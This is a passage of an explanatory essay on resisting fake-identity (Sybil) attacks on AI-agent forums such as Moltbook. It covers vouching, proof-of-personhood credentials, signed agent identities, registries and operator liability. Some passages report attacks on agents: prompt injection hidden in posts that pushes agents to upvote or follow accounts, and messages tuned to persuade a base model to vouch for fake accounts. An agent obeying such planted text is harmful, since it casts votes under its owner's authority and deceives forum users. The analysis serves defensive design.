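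Agents may also vary less than people in how willing they are to link to other accounts. Zenity Labs tested drafts on its own agents before posting them on Moltbook, and an operator could do the same until it found a message that persuades a given base model to follow or vouch for an account. The message might then work on many agents that run on that model. If so, Íntegro would have few careful members to rely on, and there would be few refusals to learn from.

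A forum could ignore one-way follows and count only mutual links, as SybilRank does, but agents may form too few of them. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of activity by 148,000 Moltbook agents. Mutual commenting between pairs of agents was rare, at 2.9%, and 65.6% of posts got no comments at all. About 86% of the agents were active in only one of the site's topic forums. A trust network built from these exchanges would be sparse and possibly split into separate communities. In such networks, the four methods that Viswanath and colleagues tested misclassified honest members as fakes.

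These figures are a rough guide because they describe comments, not follows or vouches. Also, more than half of the posts were automated messages for trading a token, which few agents had reason to answer. If most of the single-forum agents were in the same large forum, the division into communities would be weaker than it appears.

Choosing the trusted accounts is harder too. Tuenti's inspectors could compare a profile photo with the stated age and look through a user's friends. On an agent forum, a model writes the honest accounts' posts as well as the fakes', so an inspector has much less evidence to judge by. The forum couldn't simply pick its most respected members either, because Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that no Moltbook accounts kept their influence for long. It would have to start from agents whose operators it already knows.

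### Making vouches scarce again

If links are worthless because agents give them out freely, a forum could limit each member to a few vouches a year or hold members responsible for the accounts they vouch for. Douceur showed that vouching fails when fakes can vouch for more fakes without limit. If vouches were restricted in either way and started from trusted accounts, an operator would have to win over honest members repeatedly.

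A limit on its own leaves little room for error. Suppose each of a million honest members gives five vouches, and 2% of the vouches go to fakes. That makes 100,000 attack edges, and at ten fakes per edge, SybilLimit could accept as many fakes as there are honest members. To keep the fakes to a tenth of that, at most 0.2% of the vouches, or one in 500, could go to them. Facebook users accepted about one in five requests from strangers, though they might have been more careful if each acceptance had used up something valuable.

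Penalties, such as losing the right to vouch after vouching for a fake account, would give members a reason to be careful. But someone has to find the fake first, and as the sums on false alarms showed, many of the accounts a detector flags may be honest. The penalty also hurts honest members more than the operator, who can abandon one persona and use another. Members who fear a penalty may refuse to vouch for any newcomer they don't know, which would shut out honest ones too.

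A forum can also use vouches without deciding who is fake. *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues) distinguishes Sybil detection from Sybil tolerance, which limits what extra identities can gain. For example, each vouch could transfer part of the voucher's own posting allowance to the new account. An agent that vouched for everyone would soon be unable to post, and fifty fakes behind a single vouch would have to share one small allowance. A mistaken vouch would let through no more than a fixed number of unwanted posts, even if no one discovered the fake.

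A forum could come closest to SybilGuard's original conditions by having operators vouch for one another and not letting agents vouch on their own. Operators could vouch only for people they know from outside the forum, and could confirm each vouch by phone. This would make attack edges rare again, because an attacker could no longer gain one by writing a persuasive post. But it would exclude anyone who runs an agent and doesn't know another member.

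## Does proof of personhood help when AI agents do the talking?

Proof of personhood gives operators another way to join a forum where they know no members. An outside party, the issuer, confirms that an account belongs to a real person whom it hasn't already counted, and the forum doesn't have to learn who that person is. This makes the issuer an authority in Douceur's sense, and the scheme depends on how well the issuer recognises someone who comes back for a second credential.

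### Four ways to count people once

The best-known biometric scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. New users visit an Orb, a device that photographs their eyes and face. World turns the iris pattern into a code and rejects anyone whose code matches an earlier one. Nearly everyone can use a biometric scheme, as *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out, but outsiders can't easily verify that the scanner has no back door. People also can't change their irises after a data leak.

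Government documents are a second way to prove personhood. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, which an issuer can check without trusting a photograph. Checks that rely on photographs are much weaker. Payments Industry Intelligence's *The dark web’s discount identity market for bank biometrics* reports that criminals can buy a scanned ID with a matching selfie for the price of a takeaway meal, and that software can fake a live camera feed.

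Event-based schemes rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. At a "pseudonym party", people enter a hall, the organisers close the doors, and each person receives one token. Halls in different cities can do this at the same time. In *Proof-of-Personhood*, Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues proposed tying identities to physical people as a fairer basis for cryptocurrencies, which otherwise favour whoever has the most computing power or coins. Idena, a blockchain that opened in 2019, moved the event online. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that all Idena members had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes, every one to three weeks. A fast solver could keep two accounts going, or very rarely three.

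The fourth route is a vouching network, which *Who Watches the Watchmen?* presents as an alternative to relying on state ID offices and companies. Vouching can show that somebody exists but is poor at showing that they have only one account. Adler and colleagues note that a person could get one credential through coworkers and another through a sports club.

### From enrolment to pseudonym

A personhood credential is a digital token that proves its holder is a distinct person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to link the holder's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

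Suppose Rosa enrols with her passport. The issuer checks that nobody has used the passport number before. Rosa's phone then creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the public key goes on the issuer's list of valid credentials. The issuer has to record that the passport is used up, but not which key Rosa added. (It should also avoid publishing her key the moment she enrols, since the timing could identify her.)

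When Rosa joins a forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is "I hold a private key that matches some key on this list." If the list has a million keys, the proof reveals only that Rosa is one of a million people.

That alone wouldn't stop her from joining twice, so her phone also computes a pseudonym for the forum, called a nullifier. In a simple version, the nullifier is H(s, f), where H is a hash function, s is Rosa's secret and f is the forum's name. The proof must also show that the secret in the formula belongs to the same credential, or she could invent a new nullifier each time. If she comes back for a second account, the formula gives the same nullifier and the forum turns her away. A different site's name gives an unrelated result, so two sites can't discover that they share a member.

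A forum can allow three accounts per person by accepting the nullifiers H(s, f, 1), H(s, f, 2) and H(s, f, 3), which don't reveal that they belong to the same person. Because the nullifiers never change, the forum can also keep out someone it has banned.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one, but this lets someone with credentials from three issuers open three accounts on a site that accepts them all. They also want credentials to expire or require regular renewal, since otherwise a stolen or sold one could work indefinitely.

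### Adoption in 2026

World has signed up more companies than forums. Worldcoin Foundation's *The New World ID* (2026) lists Docusign, Okta, Tinder, Vercel and Zoom. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) notes that World has struggled to attract everyday internet users. In July, World raised $52 million to expand on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, 2026).

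Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that in June 2026 the firm behind World had just laid off staff and planned to shrink in most of its markets, concentrating on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The firm will charge the apps that check credentials and keep the service free for users. The article describes a partnership with Reddit as in progress, which seems to be the closest any large forum has come to adopting World ID.

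Biometric Update reports 450 million sign-ups, but other reports put the number of verified people at about 18 million. If the lower figure is right, a forum that required an Orb check could admit roughly one person in 450 worldwide.

World now offers weaker proofs too. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, a "Proof of Presence" needs only a quick phone check, and a "Proof of Attributes" confirms details such as age from a government document. Only the "Proof of Human", which requires an Orb, is supposed to show that a person is unique. A forum that accepted a Proof of Presence in place of a Proof of Human would have no real limit on accounts.

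Government schemes are less visible in this market, though in 2024 Adler and colleagues cited British Columbia's Person Credential and the European Union's digital identity wallets as related efforts. Idena abandoned strict equality between persons in May 2022, after the events described below.

### People who back agents

In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID to AI agents. World calls the result a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Snow (2026) described the company as "helping bots borrow a person's humanity" in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*.

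One person can back many agents, and each site sets its own limit per person, according to Noda (2026), a software engineer. Since an expansion in June, users connect a World ID through a web interface, generate an API key (a string that a program presents to gain access) and link it to an agent such as Claude Code or OpenClaw, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained. World tested this with 500 hats, capping the number per person, and sending extra agents gave nobody a better chance of getting one.

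World argues that such limits will matter more as agents multiply, because the number of people is finite. It also expects websites to block agents that can't show a person behind them, and cites Amazon's blocking of an agent called Muse. World has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells proof of personhood, but its reasoning about limits holds for hats, since each hat goes to a person no matter who filled in the form.

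KYA-OS, a rival, addresses a different problem. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* describes it as a way for a service to learn which agent it is dealing with, who sent it and whether that person authorised the action. A forum could use this to count agents per sender, but only if each sender has a single identity.

Adler and colleagues proposed person-backed agents in 2024. Under their scheme, a site could see that several agents belong to the same person without learning who it is, and could suspend that person's right to back agents if one of them did harm. They expected the scheme to work even if it were voluntary, because honest people would verify their agents and unverified ones would look suspicious. That reasoning assumes a dishonest operator can't easily find people willing to lend their credentials.

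### Idena's rented people

A personhood credential shows that a person exists, but not that they wrote a post, read it or agree with it. Adler and colleagues expected "authentication farms", where people verify themselves on a site and then hand the account to an AI. Idena shows how quickly this can happen.

Ohlhaver and colleagues found that Idena's puzzles kept bots from creating accounts between August 2019 and May 2022, though they warned that newer models might solve the puzzles. Idena's designers also tried to discourage people from selling their accounts. They locked a fifth of each member's rewards in the account, and anyone with its private key could withdraw that money and destroy the account. Buying an account was therefore risky, because the seller could take the buyer's payment and then withdraw the locked rewards.

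Organisers avoided this problem by paying people to keep turning up. Participants solved the puzzles at each session, while the organiser held the keys and collected the rewards. Some organisers distributed altered software that hid the keys, so participants may not have known they had an account to control. One Russian organiser said he had found over 500 people who would work for local currency. An Indonesian organiser had more than 1,400 paid accounts.

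By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of these controlled about 19%. Some groups may have been voluntary partnerships, since running an account was a chore, and the public records can't be used to tell which ones were. The difference hardly matters for counting opinions, because one party controlled each group's accounts either way.

Nikulin founded Idena and Berman held its tokens, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure. Idena paid people to be members, with a median reward of $14 per session. An ordinary forum gives organisers no such income, but an operator who wants to sway one brings money from outside.

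### What a thousand voices cost

Suppose an attacker rents m credentials at a price of p each, and each credential can back k agents. If the forum counts every agent, the attacker has m × k voices. With a cap of c voices per credential, the attacker has m × min(k, c) voices, and each costs p / min(k, c).

Reported prices for verified Worldcoin identities differ by a factor of sixty. In 2023 Gizmodo relayed a report that people in China were buying them from Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. Worldcoin said the sellers were transferring verified World IDs, not iris scans, but that distinction doesn't protect a forum that accepts those IDs. More recently the investigator ZachXBT posted a screenshot of verified accounts advertised from $0.50, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*, though the screenshot doesn't prove that the accounts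 work.

| Voices per credential | Credentials for 1,000 voices | Cost at $0.50 | Cost at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $500 | $30,000 |
| 10 | 100 | $50 | $3,000 |
| 100 | 10 | $5 | $300 |

The thousand X personas priced earlier cost $820 a month in the cheap case, including $100 for phone checks. Replacing the phone checks with one credential per persona would raise the total to $1,220 at the lower credential price and $30,720 at the higher one. The lower price would be a minor obstacle, but the higher one would deter many small operators. If each credential could back ten agents, getting past World's iris scan at the lower price would cost less per agent than passing a phone check.

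Idena also offers a way to estimate rent. Ohlhaver and colleagues say a session takes a participant roughly 15 minutes, and they put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. At those wages, paying a thousand people to attend two sessions a month would cost about $360 in Indonesia or $1,090 in Russia, plus the expense of finding and managing them.

These calculations all assume that the thousandth credential costs the same as the first, which is unlikely. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging a scheme by what an attacker pays for the second, third and nth key. Ideally, the first key is free and a second can't be bought at any price. In a real scheme, the price should rise as the attacker runs out of willing sellers, but nobody seems to have measured how fast.

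Adler and colleagues expect scarcity to keep the price of credentials high, since someone with only one has more to lose by selling it. But a person can rent out access to a single site. If Rosa never uses the forum, she can verify an account there, hand it over and keep her private key. She would lose nothing if the forum banned the account, because the ban would apply only to a pseudonym she didn't want, and the privacy that protects honest holders also prevents other sites from finding out.

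A forum could require the person behind an account to pass a new check for each post. The thousand personas wrote 30,000 posts a month. At ten seconds per check, approving them all on a phone would take 83 hours and cost between $60 and $182 at the wages above. The checks would show that somebody approved each post, but not that they had read it.

Banning agents from verified accounts is a weak solution. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a site would struggle to notice when a member hands over an account after signing up. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* argues that people work around unconditional bans, and that a site learns more by stating a policy and recording the exceptions.

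### Theft, coercion and dishonest issuers

A thief who copies Rosa's private key can join any site she hasn't joined, and she may never notice, because nobody can show her where her credential has been used. Replacing stolen credentials quickly makes them less valuable. But if the old credential keeps working, its holder can falsely report a theft, collect a new one and sell the old one. To cancel the right credential, the issuer needs a record of which credential belongs to whom, which it may not have kept, to protect privacy.

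Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes World as saying that its Orb check is a one-time process. A buyer therefore doesn't need the seller to come back, unlike Idena's organisers, who needed participants to return. According to index.vn, an upgrade in 2026 added account recovery and replaceable keys. If sellers can use these to reclaim accounts they sold, buyers will trust the market less, much as Idena's locked deposits discouraged outright sales, though renting accounts by the month would still work.

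Even without a market for accounts, an employer, a relative or a gang can force people to enrol and hand over their accounts, which still look valid to a forum. Ohlhaver and colleagues reproduce an organiser's photograph of children taking part in Idena's sessions. It isn't clear whether anyone paid the children or whether they thought it was a game.

A dishonest issuer is the worst case, because it doesn't need real people. It can add 10,000 invented keys to its own list, and a forum will receive 10,000 valid proofs with different pseudonyms. Since no proof reveals which key it came from, the forum can't tell which ones are based on invented keys. Auditors could compare the length of the list with the number of people who enrolled, if they can trust the enrolment records. The governments that investigators linked to the campaigns of 2026 also issue passports. A forum that accepts every state's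 documents has to trust every state, because an attacker needs only one that is willing to help.

### Exclusion, surveillance and power

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees often struggle to get or keep one. Frequent checks also put off people who are uncomfortable with technology. Adler and colleagues reply that sites should accept several kinds of credential and require them only for extra features. They add that an easily available credential could help people whom document checks already exclude. Their reply is reasonable for a site where verification earns a badge, but weaker for one where unverified members can't vote.

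Privacy groups object to collecting biometrics at all, and World has met resistance from regulators in countries including Spain, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. The cryptography addresses part of this objection by preventing both the issuer and the sites from tracking a credential across sites. Sites can still track people by browser or internet address, and writing style can still identify an author. A dishonest site could also ask members to upload a passport photo to "renew" a credential that never required one.

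A personhood credential never reveals a name, so it is much less intrusive than a real-name policy, but it can still limit pseudonymity. If a site allows only one account per person, everything a person writes there appears under the same pseudonym, and they can't open a separate account to ask about an illness or criticise an employer. A forum can allow three unlinked accounts, as in the formula above, if it accepts that every rented credential will then provide three accounts too. If people refuse to verify, readers may start to dismiss them as bots.

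Whoever issues the credentials also decides who counts as a person. A hostile government could deny them to dissidents, and a company could change its fees or decide which sites may use them. Adler and colleagues recommend several competing issuers, outside audits, open-source software and possibly an international body like the one that coordinates internet domain names. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, whose products add to the demand for such checks. Having several issuers limits the power of each, but it also lets one person get more accounts and lets attackers choose which issuer to deceive.

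### One voice per person on a forum of agents

On a site for people, a cap of one account per person excludes nobody's opinion. The legitimate members of a site such as Moltbook are agents, and one person may run several that have each learned something different. If the forum admitted only one of them, it would lose useful reports.

It makes more sense to limit how many times each person is counted than to limit how many agents can post. The forum could let every agent post and use the pseudonyms to show how many different people are behind each answer. In the thread about the backup program, if each operator were one verified person, operator A's eighty agents would count as one person and "no" would win three to two.

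Operator A could then rent two more credentials at $30 each and win by four to three for $60. In small threads decided by a few participants, the cap barely raises the cost of an attack. The cap works best in large votes, where an attacker needs thousands of people and one of them may reveal the scheme.

Raising the cap on agents per person mainly helps attackers, because they use the full allowance. Suppose 1,000 honest people run an average of 1.2 agents each, and an attacker rents 100 credentials. If the forum counts one voice per person, the attacker has 100 of 1,100 voices, or 9%. If it counts up to ten agents per person, the attacker has 1,000 of 2,200, or 45%.

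Companies don't fit the scheme well. If employees can lend their credentials to their employer, a firm with 500 employees could have 500 voices while a lone developer has one, even if nobody rents out credentials. If each firm gets a single voice instead, someone has to verify firms, and registering a second company is easier than passing an iris scan as a second person. Agents that no particular person supervises, like those that filled the German wiki, would have no voice until an employee agreed to take responsibility for them.

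The cap also doesn't prevent mistakes that honest agents inherit from a shared base model, or stop a lone adversary from persuading the agents around it. That adversary could be a verified person's only agent.

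## What can an agent's verified identity prove?

A personhood credential describes the human behind an account. A forum can also ask for an agent identity, which is a verifiable record tying the agent itself to a key, an operator, a developer or a model. Such a record can attest to five things, and a Sybil attacker who wants a second identity has to do something different for each.

| What the record attests | How a forum checks it | How an attacker gets another |
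|---|---|---|
| The same key as before | Verify a signature with the public key it already has | Generate a new key, at no cost |
| The operator | Ask whoever vouches for the key, such as an identity provider or company register | Open another account, register another company or borrow a name |
| The developer | Verify a signature from the company that provides the agent | Become a customer twice |
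| The model and code | Compare a chip's signed measurement with a published one | Start another copy |
| Authority to act for someone | Verify a token signed by that person | Have the same person sign another token |

Only the operator's identity helps a forum count separate parties. The other four have other uses, but one operator can duplicate them with almost no effort.

Even keys don't always match agents one to one. In the British test where Mythos 5 invented supporters, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had made. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys. Conversely, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that an operator can authenticate with a newly generated key, however many identities it already has.

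### IDs for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID includes an identifier, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. It also includes attributes, such as test results, past incidents or the name of the deployer (the company that runs the system for its users).

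An ID system has to guard against people altering an ID on its way to the reader, forging one in a deployer's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest an existing remedy for each: encrypted connections, digital signatures, and a cryptographic link between the ID and what the agent writes. None of these would stop one customer from using a thousand genuine IDs obtained in the ordinary way.

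The most useful attribute against a Sybil attack is a link from an agent's ID to the instance that created it. If an agent starts forty others and each of their IDs links back to it, a forum can treat them as one group. But the deployer can add the link only if it knows that one instance created the other. A user can paste an old session's text into a new one without leaving a link. Chan and colleagues say that a deployer could search its users' inputs for such copies, but they consider this so invasive that it should be reserved for high-stakes settings.

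Giving each instance its own ID can also make one honest agent look like many. A Moltbook agent that visited every half hour and started each visit with an empty context would use 48 IDs a day unless its deployer linked them.

### Signed web requests

Programs that fetch web pages usually announce a name, which anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth adds a signature so that a site can check the sender's identity (Rijo, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, 2026). The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), is by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google. Each request carries the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the web address where the sender publishes its public keys. The site fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then recognise, limit or block the sender by that address. The sender can replace a key without losing its identity, because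 the identity is the address.

A signature must cover at least the name of the site, the key address, and the times at which the signature starts and expires. If it covers only these, anyone who captures the request can reuse the signature on any other request to the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. On a forum, a signature made for reading the front page would therefore also work for posting a comment. To prevent this, the agent has to sign the action, the page and a hash of the text it is sending as well. The draft leaves these optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

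Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or whether it is harmless, and that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the protocol for honest senders that want sites to recognise them.

A forum that counts signed identities also has to choose whether to count key addresses or domains. One domain can host a thousand key addresses, so counting addresses would let its owner count as a thousand participants. Counting domains would reduce that owner to one participant, but it would also count a thousand unrelated customers who share a hosting company's domain as one. An attacker could still buy more domains for a few dollars each.

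### One signed post from start to finish

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to show whom an agent acts for. The method extends OpenID Connect, the system behind "sign in with" buttons, and OAuth, which lets an app use someone's account without their password. The example below combines the method's tokens with a Web Bot Auth signature.

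Nadia runs an agent that tests backup programs. She logs in to an identity provider, which signs an ID token describing her. Her agent's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key. Nadia registers the agent with the provider. A second token, the agent-ID token, describes the agent and can include its public key, base model and known limitations.

Nadia then signs a delegation token. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, which tie it to her and to this agent. It allows the agent to post and comment on one forum until 31 December, but not to vote. It also gives an address where anyone can check whether she has cancelled the token.

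On Monday the agent opens an old archive with version 5 of the program and writes, "Version 5 opened my archive from 2023." The software computes a digest of that sentence and signs it together with the forum's name, the posting page, the current time and an expiry time five minutes later. It sends the post with the signature and the tokens.

The forum fetches the agent's public key and verifies the signature. It recomputes the digest, so a single changed word would make the check fail. It confirms that Nadia signed the delegation token, that the hashes match, that the token allows posting, and that she hasn't cancelled it. It keeps a record of recent signatures and rejects repeats, so that a thief can't send the same post again within the five minutes.

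On Tuesday somebody copies the private key. Nadia notices on Friday, cancels the delegation token and removes the public key from her site. The forum rejects the next post, but by then the thief could have posted 144 times at the agent's usual pace of once every half hour. The forum can't use signatures to tell those posts from Nadia's. If she knows when the key was copied, the forum can only mark every post after that as doubtful.

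Together, these checks prove only that someone holding the agent's key sent exactly these words under Nadia's authority. The archive may not have opened, Nadia may not have dictated the sentence, and she may have forty other agents registered with other identity providers.

Longer chains are harder to check. If Nadia's agent hires a second agent to post for it, the forum has to verify both steps. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require sites to validate the whole chain and check that no agent passes on more authority than it has. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for this. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026), a draft with no formal standing yet, describes how to bind an access token to the key that signs the requests, which would make a stolen token useless without the key.

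### What a chip can attest

In the example, the forum has only Nadia's word for which model her agent runs on. Hardware attestation can provide better evidence. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. When a program starts there, the chip computes a hash of the code and any model files loaded with it, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The forum can compare the signed hash with the hash of a published program. It still has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the sealed area.

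Eighty copies of a program produce the same hash whether eighty people run them or one does. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure a running agent is unique without tying it to hardware, because anyone with the model's files can copy them. A forum could allow one account per chip, but this would be a resource test like those Douceur analysed. An operator could rent eighty machines for an hour, enrol eighty accounts and return the machines.

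The measurement also has to include the operator's instructions. In the thread about old archives, operator A's agents could run the same approved program as everyone else's and differ only in an instruction to answer "yes".

Attestation would help more with honest copies of one model, because a forum could see which matching answers came from the same model and give them less weight. For agents that call a model on a company's servers, the company would have to supply the attestation.

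### An open registry in practice

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls. It specifies separate registries for identities, reviews, and independent checks of an agent's work, which could include hardware attestation. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They found no working version of the registry for independent checks.

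| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

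The flags are based on signs of coordination, so some flagged reviewers may be honest automated services. But the low cost is a problem even if many of the flags are wrong. The registry forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another blockchain address. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, yet a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its score to zero, because the registry averages ratings without limiting their size. The standard's designers expected outside services to filter reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues say those services don't exist yet.

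The number of owners is no clearer than it was on Moltbook. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of the agents. Some large holders are platforms that register identities for other people, so this concentration may not mean that a few operators run most of the agents. One account on Base passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to different addresses. On BNB Smart Chain, ownership looked much more even, but two template descriptions covered 85.2% of the agents that had a usable description. Those agents could belong to many customers of the same product or to one operator with many wallets.

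*Who is the 'I' in AI?* suggests using blockchain fees to discourage extra identities. ERC-8004 already charges such fees, but most of its registrations are still placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 transactions registered 15,607 agents. A fee would have to be much higher to be effective, and it would also deter honest hobbyists.

An agent's identity in this system is also a token that its owner can sell. The reviews stay attached to the agent's number, so a buyer gets a reputation that somebody else earned.

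### Meta's registry and Muse's signatures

In March 2026 Meta announced it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders. In an internal message, Meta executive Vishal Shah wrote that Moltbook's team had built a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*. Publicly, Meta praised the forum's "always-on directory", as The Next Web reported in *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*.

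Shah's description was too favorable, since one person can register agents through several X accounts. The Next Web also reports that one of the forum's most alarming posts came from a person using an agent's credentials. An owner's name in such a registry gives investigators a starting point, but it doesn't show that two agents have different owners.

Meta has also begun to sign requests from Muse, its personal agent, which browses and shops for people from cloud servers. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed the signatures from around 12 October. Meta hadn't announced them, and by the end of the month they still covered only a small share of Muse's traffic. A site can use the signature to distinguish Muse from an impostor. But the signature identifies Meta, not the person who sent the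 agent, so twenty signed posts could all come from one person.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has a partial remedy. Its "Hashed User ID" lets a site block one abusive user of a shared agent without blocking the others (Rijo, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, 2026). A forum could presumably use the same ID to detect that twenty posts came from one Muse account, but not that one person had opened twenty accounts. Cloudflare's proposals are mainly for agents that companies host. But Moltbook's members mostly came from OpenClaw, which runs on people's own computers (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026).

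Standards are still at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted Web Bot Auth as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026. In the same month, its OAuth group held meetings on whether old assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). Cloudflare has announced a coalition to bring further proposals on delegation to standards bodies, but hasn't named its members.

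The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on agent identity, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the concept paper in April, it listed five areas to work on but gave no implementation guidance. Most of this work concerns who an agent is and what it may do. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current standard guarantees that two registered agents are separate entities.

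### When honest agents speak for an attacker

An attacker who can't register enough identities can steal some. The open database that Wiz found at Moltbook contained about 1.5 million access tokens, each of which let its holder act as the corresponding agent. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, warns that an operator could take over agents with good reputations and use them to make a story look widely accepted.

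Signatures would have prevented this leak from letting anyone impersonate the agents. Moltbook stored the secret that each agent used to log in, whereas a site that checks signatures needs to store only the public key, which a thief cannot use to log in. The private keys would still be on thousands of home computers, but an attacker would have to break into them one at a time.

An attacker may not need the key. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a post so that an agent reading it follows them. Tran cites a count of 506 such attacks in Moltbook's first 72 hours, some of which could push agents to upvote posts or follow accounts. If an agent obeys, it signs the vote with its own key, under its owner's real authority, so every check in Nadia's example succeeds.

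Limiting each operator's influence makes stolen and hijacked agents more valuable to attackers. If a forum counts one voice per operator, an attacker gets only one voice by registering fifty agents, but gets fifty by hijacking agents that belong to fifty different operators.

### The case for holding operators liable

Reid and colleagues recommend tying each agent to the person or organisation it serves, so that others can see when several agents serve the same one. A forum could then limit the total number of posts, votes or new accounts across all of an operator's agents. It could also ban the operator, since banning a single account achieves little. An identity deters misuse only if someone uses it to impose consequences. Chugh and colleagues treat identity as the lowest of five layers of infrastructure for agents, with investigation and enforcement at the top.

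Suppose faked agreement earns operator A $10,000. If there is a 5% chance of the accounts being traced to A, the attack loses money on average only if the penalty is above $200,000. If verified identities raise that chance to 50%, a penalty above $20,000 is enough. Verified identities therefore cut the penalty needed to deter A by a factor of ten, provided that A can pay it.

A shell company with no assets can't pay. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents do business through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", with a national registry that records each company's owners and public keys. Another agent could check a signature against the registry in an estimated 100 to 300 milliseconds and trace the company to its owners. A deposit would also help. If each operator had to lock up $500, an attacker posing as a hundred operators would need $50,000 in advance, but a student with one useful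 agent would also have to find $500.

China's voluntary scheme might allow accountability without making names public. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes how the Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity once and gives a second body only a reference code, which that body links to the person's agents. Neither body can connect an agent to a name from its own records, but together they can when there is reason to investigate. This protects people from a single curious official or stolen database, but much less from a state that controls both bodies.

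Because the identity check happens only once, a person who takes it on someone else's behalf can keep adding agents by registering more keys. The paper concedes that this is a weaker deterrent than a new check for every agent.

Liability would do little against several of the 2026 campaigns, because investigators traced them to governments that are unlikely to punish their own operators. It would work better against commercial manipulation, such as a company faking complaints about a rival's backup program. But Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

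### Privacy, gatekeepers and unlisted agents

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why we want to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for. An agent's ID can reveal a good deal about its user even if it doesn't name them. Chan and colleagues note that the times and details of an agent's activity can help others work out who the user is, that governments could demand a deployer's records, and that services could use IDs to rank people unfairly.

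They also worry that advertisers and political groups could single out particular agents to influence. An ID that displays an agent's base model would help an attacker choose a model that is good at persuading that agent. A forum could avoid this by collecting the information for its own calculations without showing it to members.

Verified identity also gives power to whoever verifies it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that if identities rest on domain names, the registrars that sell those names become the central authorities. Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking bots, first proposed Web Bot Auth, helped write the draft, and has published a format for curated lists of signing agents. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack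 at the IETF* that the freedom to read public information with automated tools is a central benefit of an open internet. The Web Bot Auth draft lets each site decide how to treat unsigned requests, but if most large sites reject them, small developers will have little choice but to sign.

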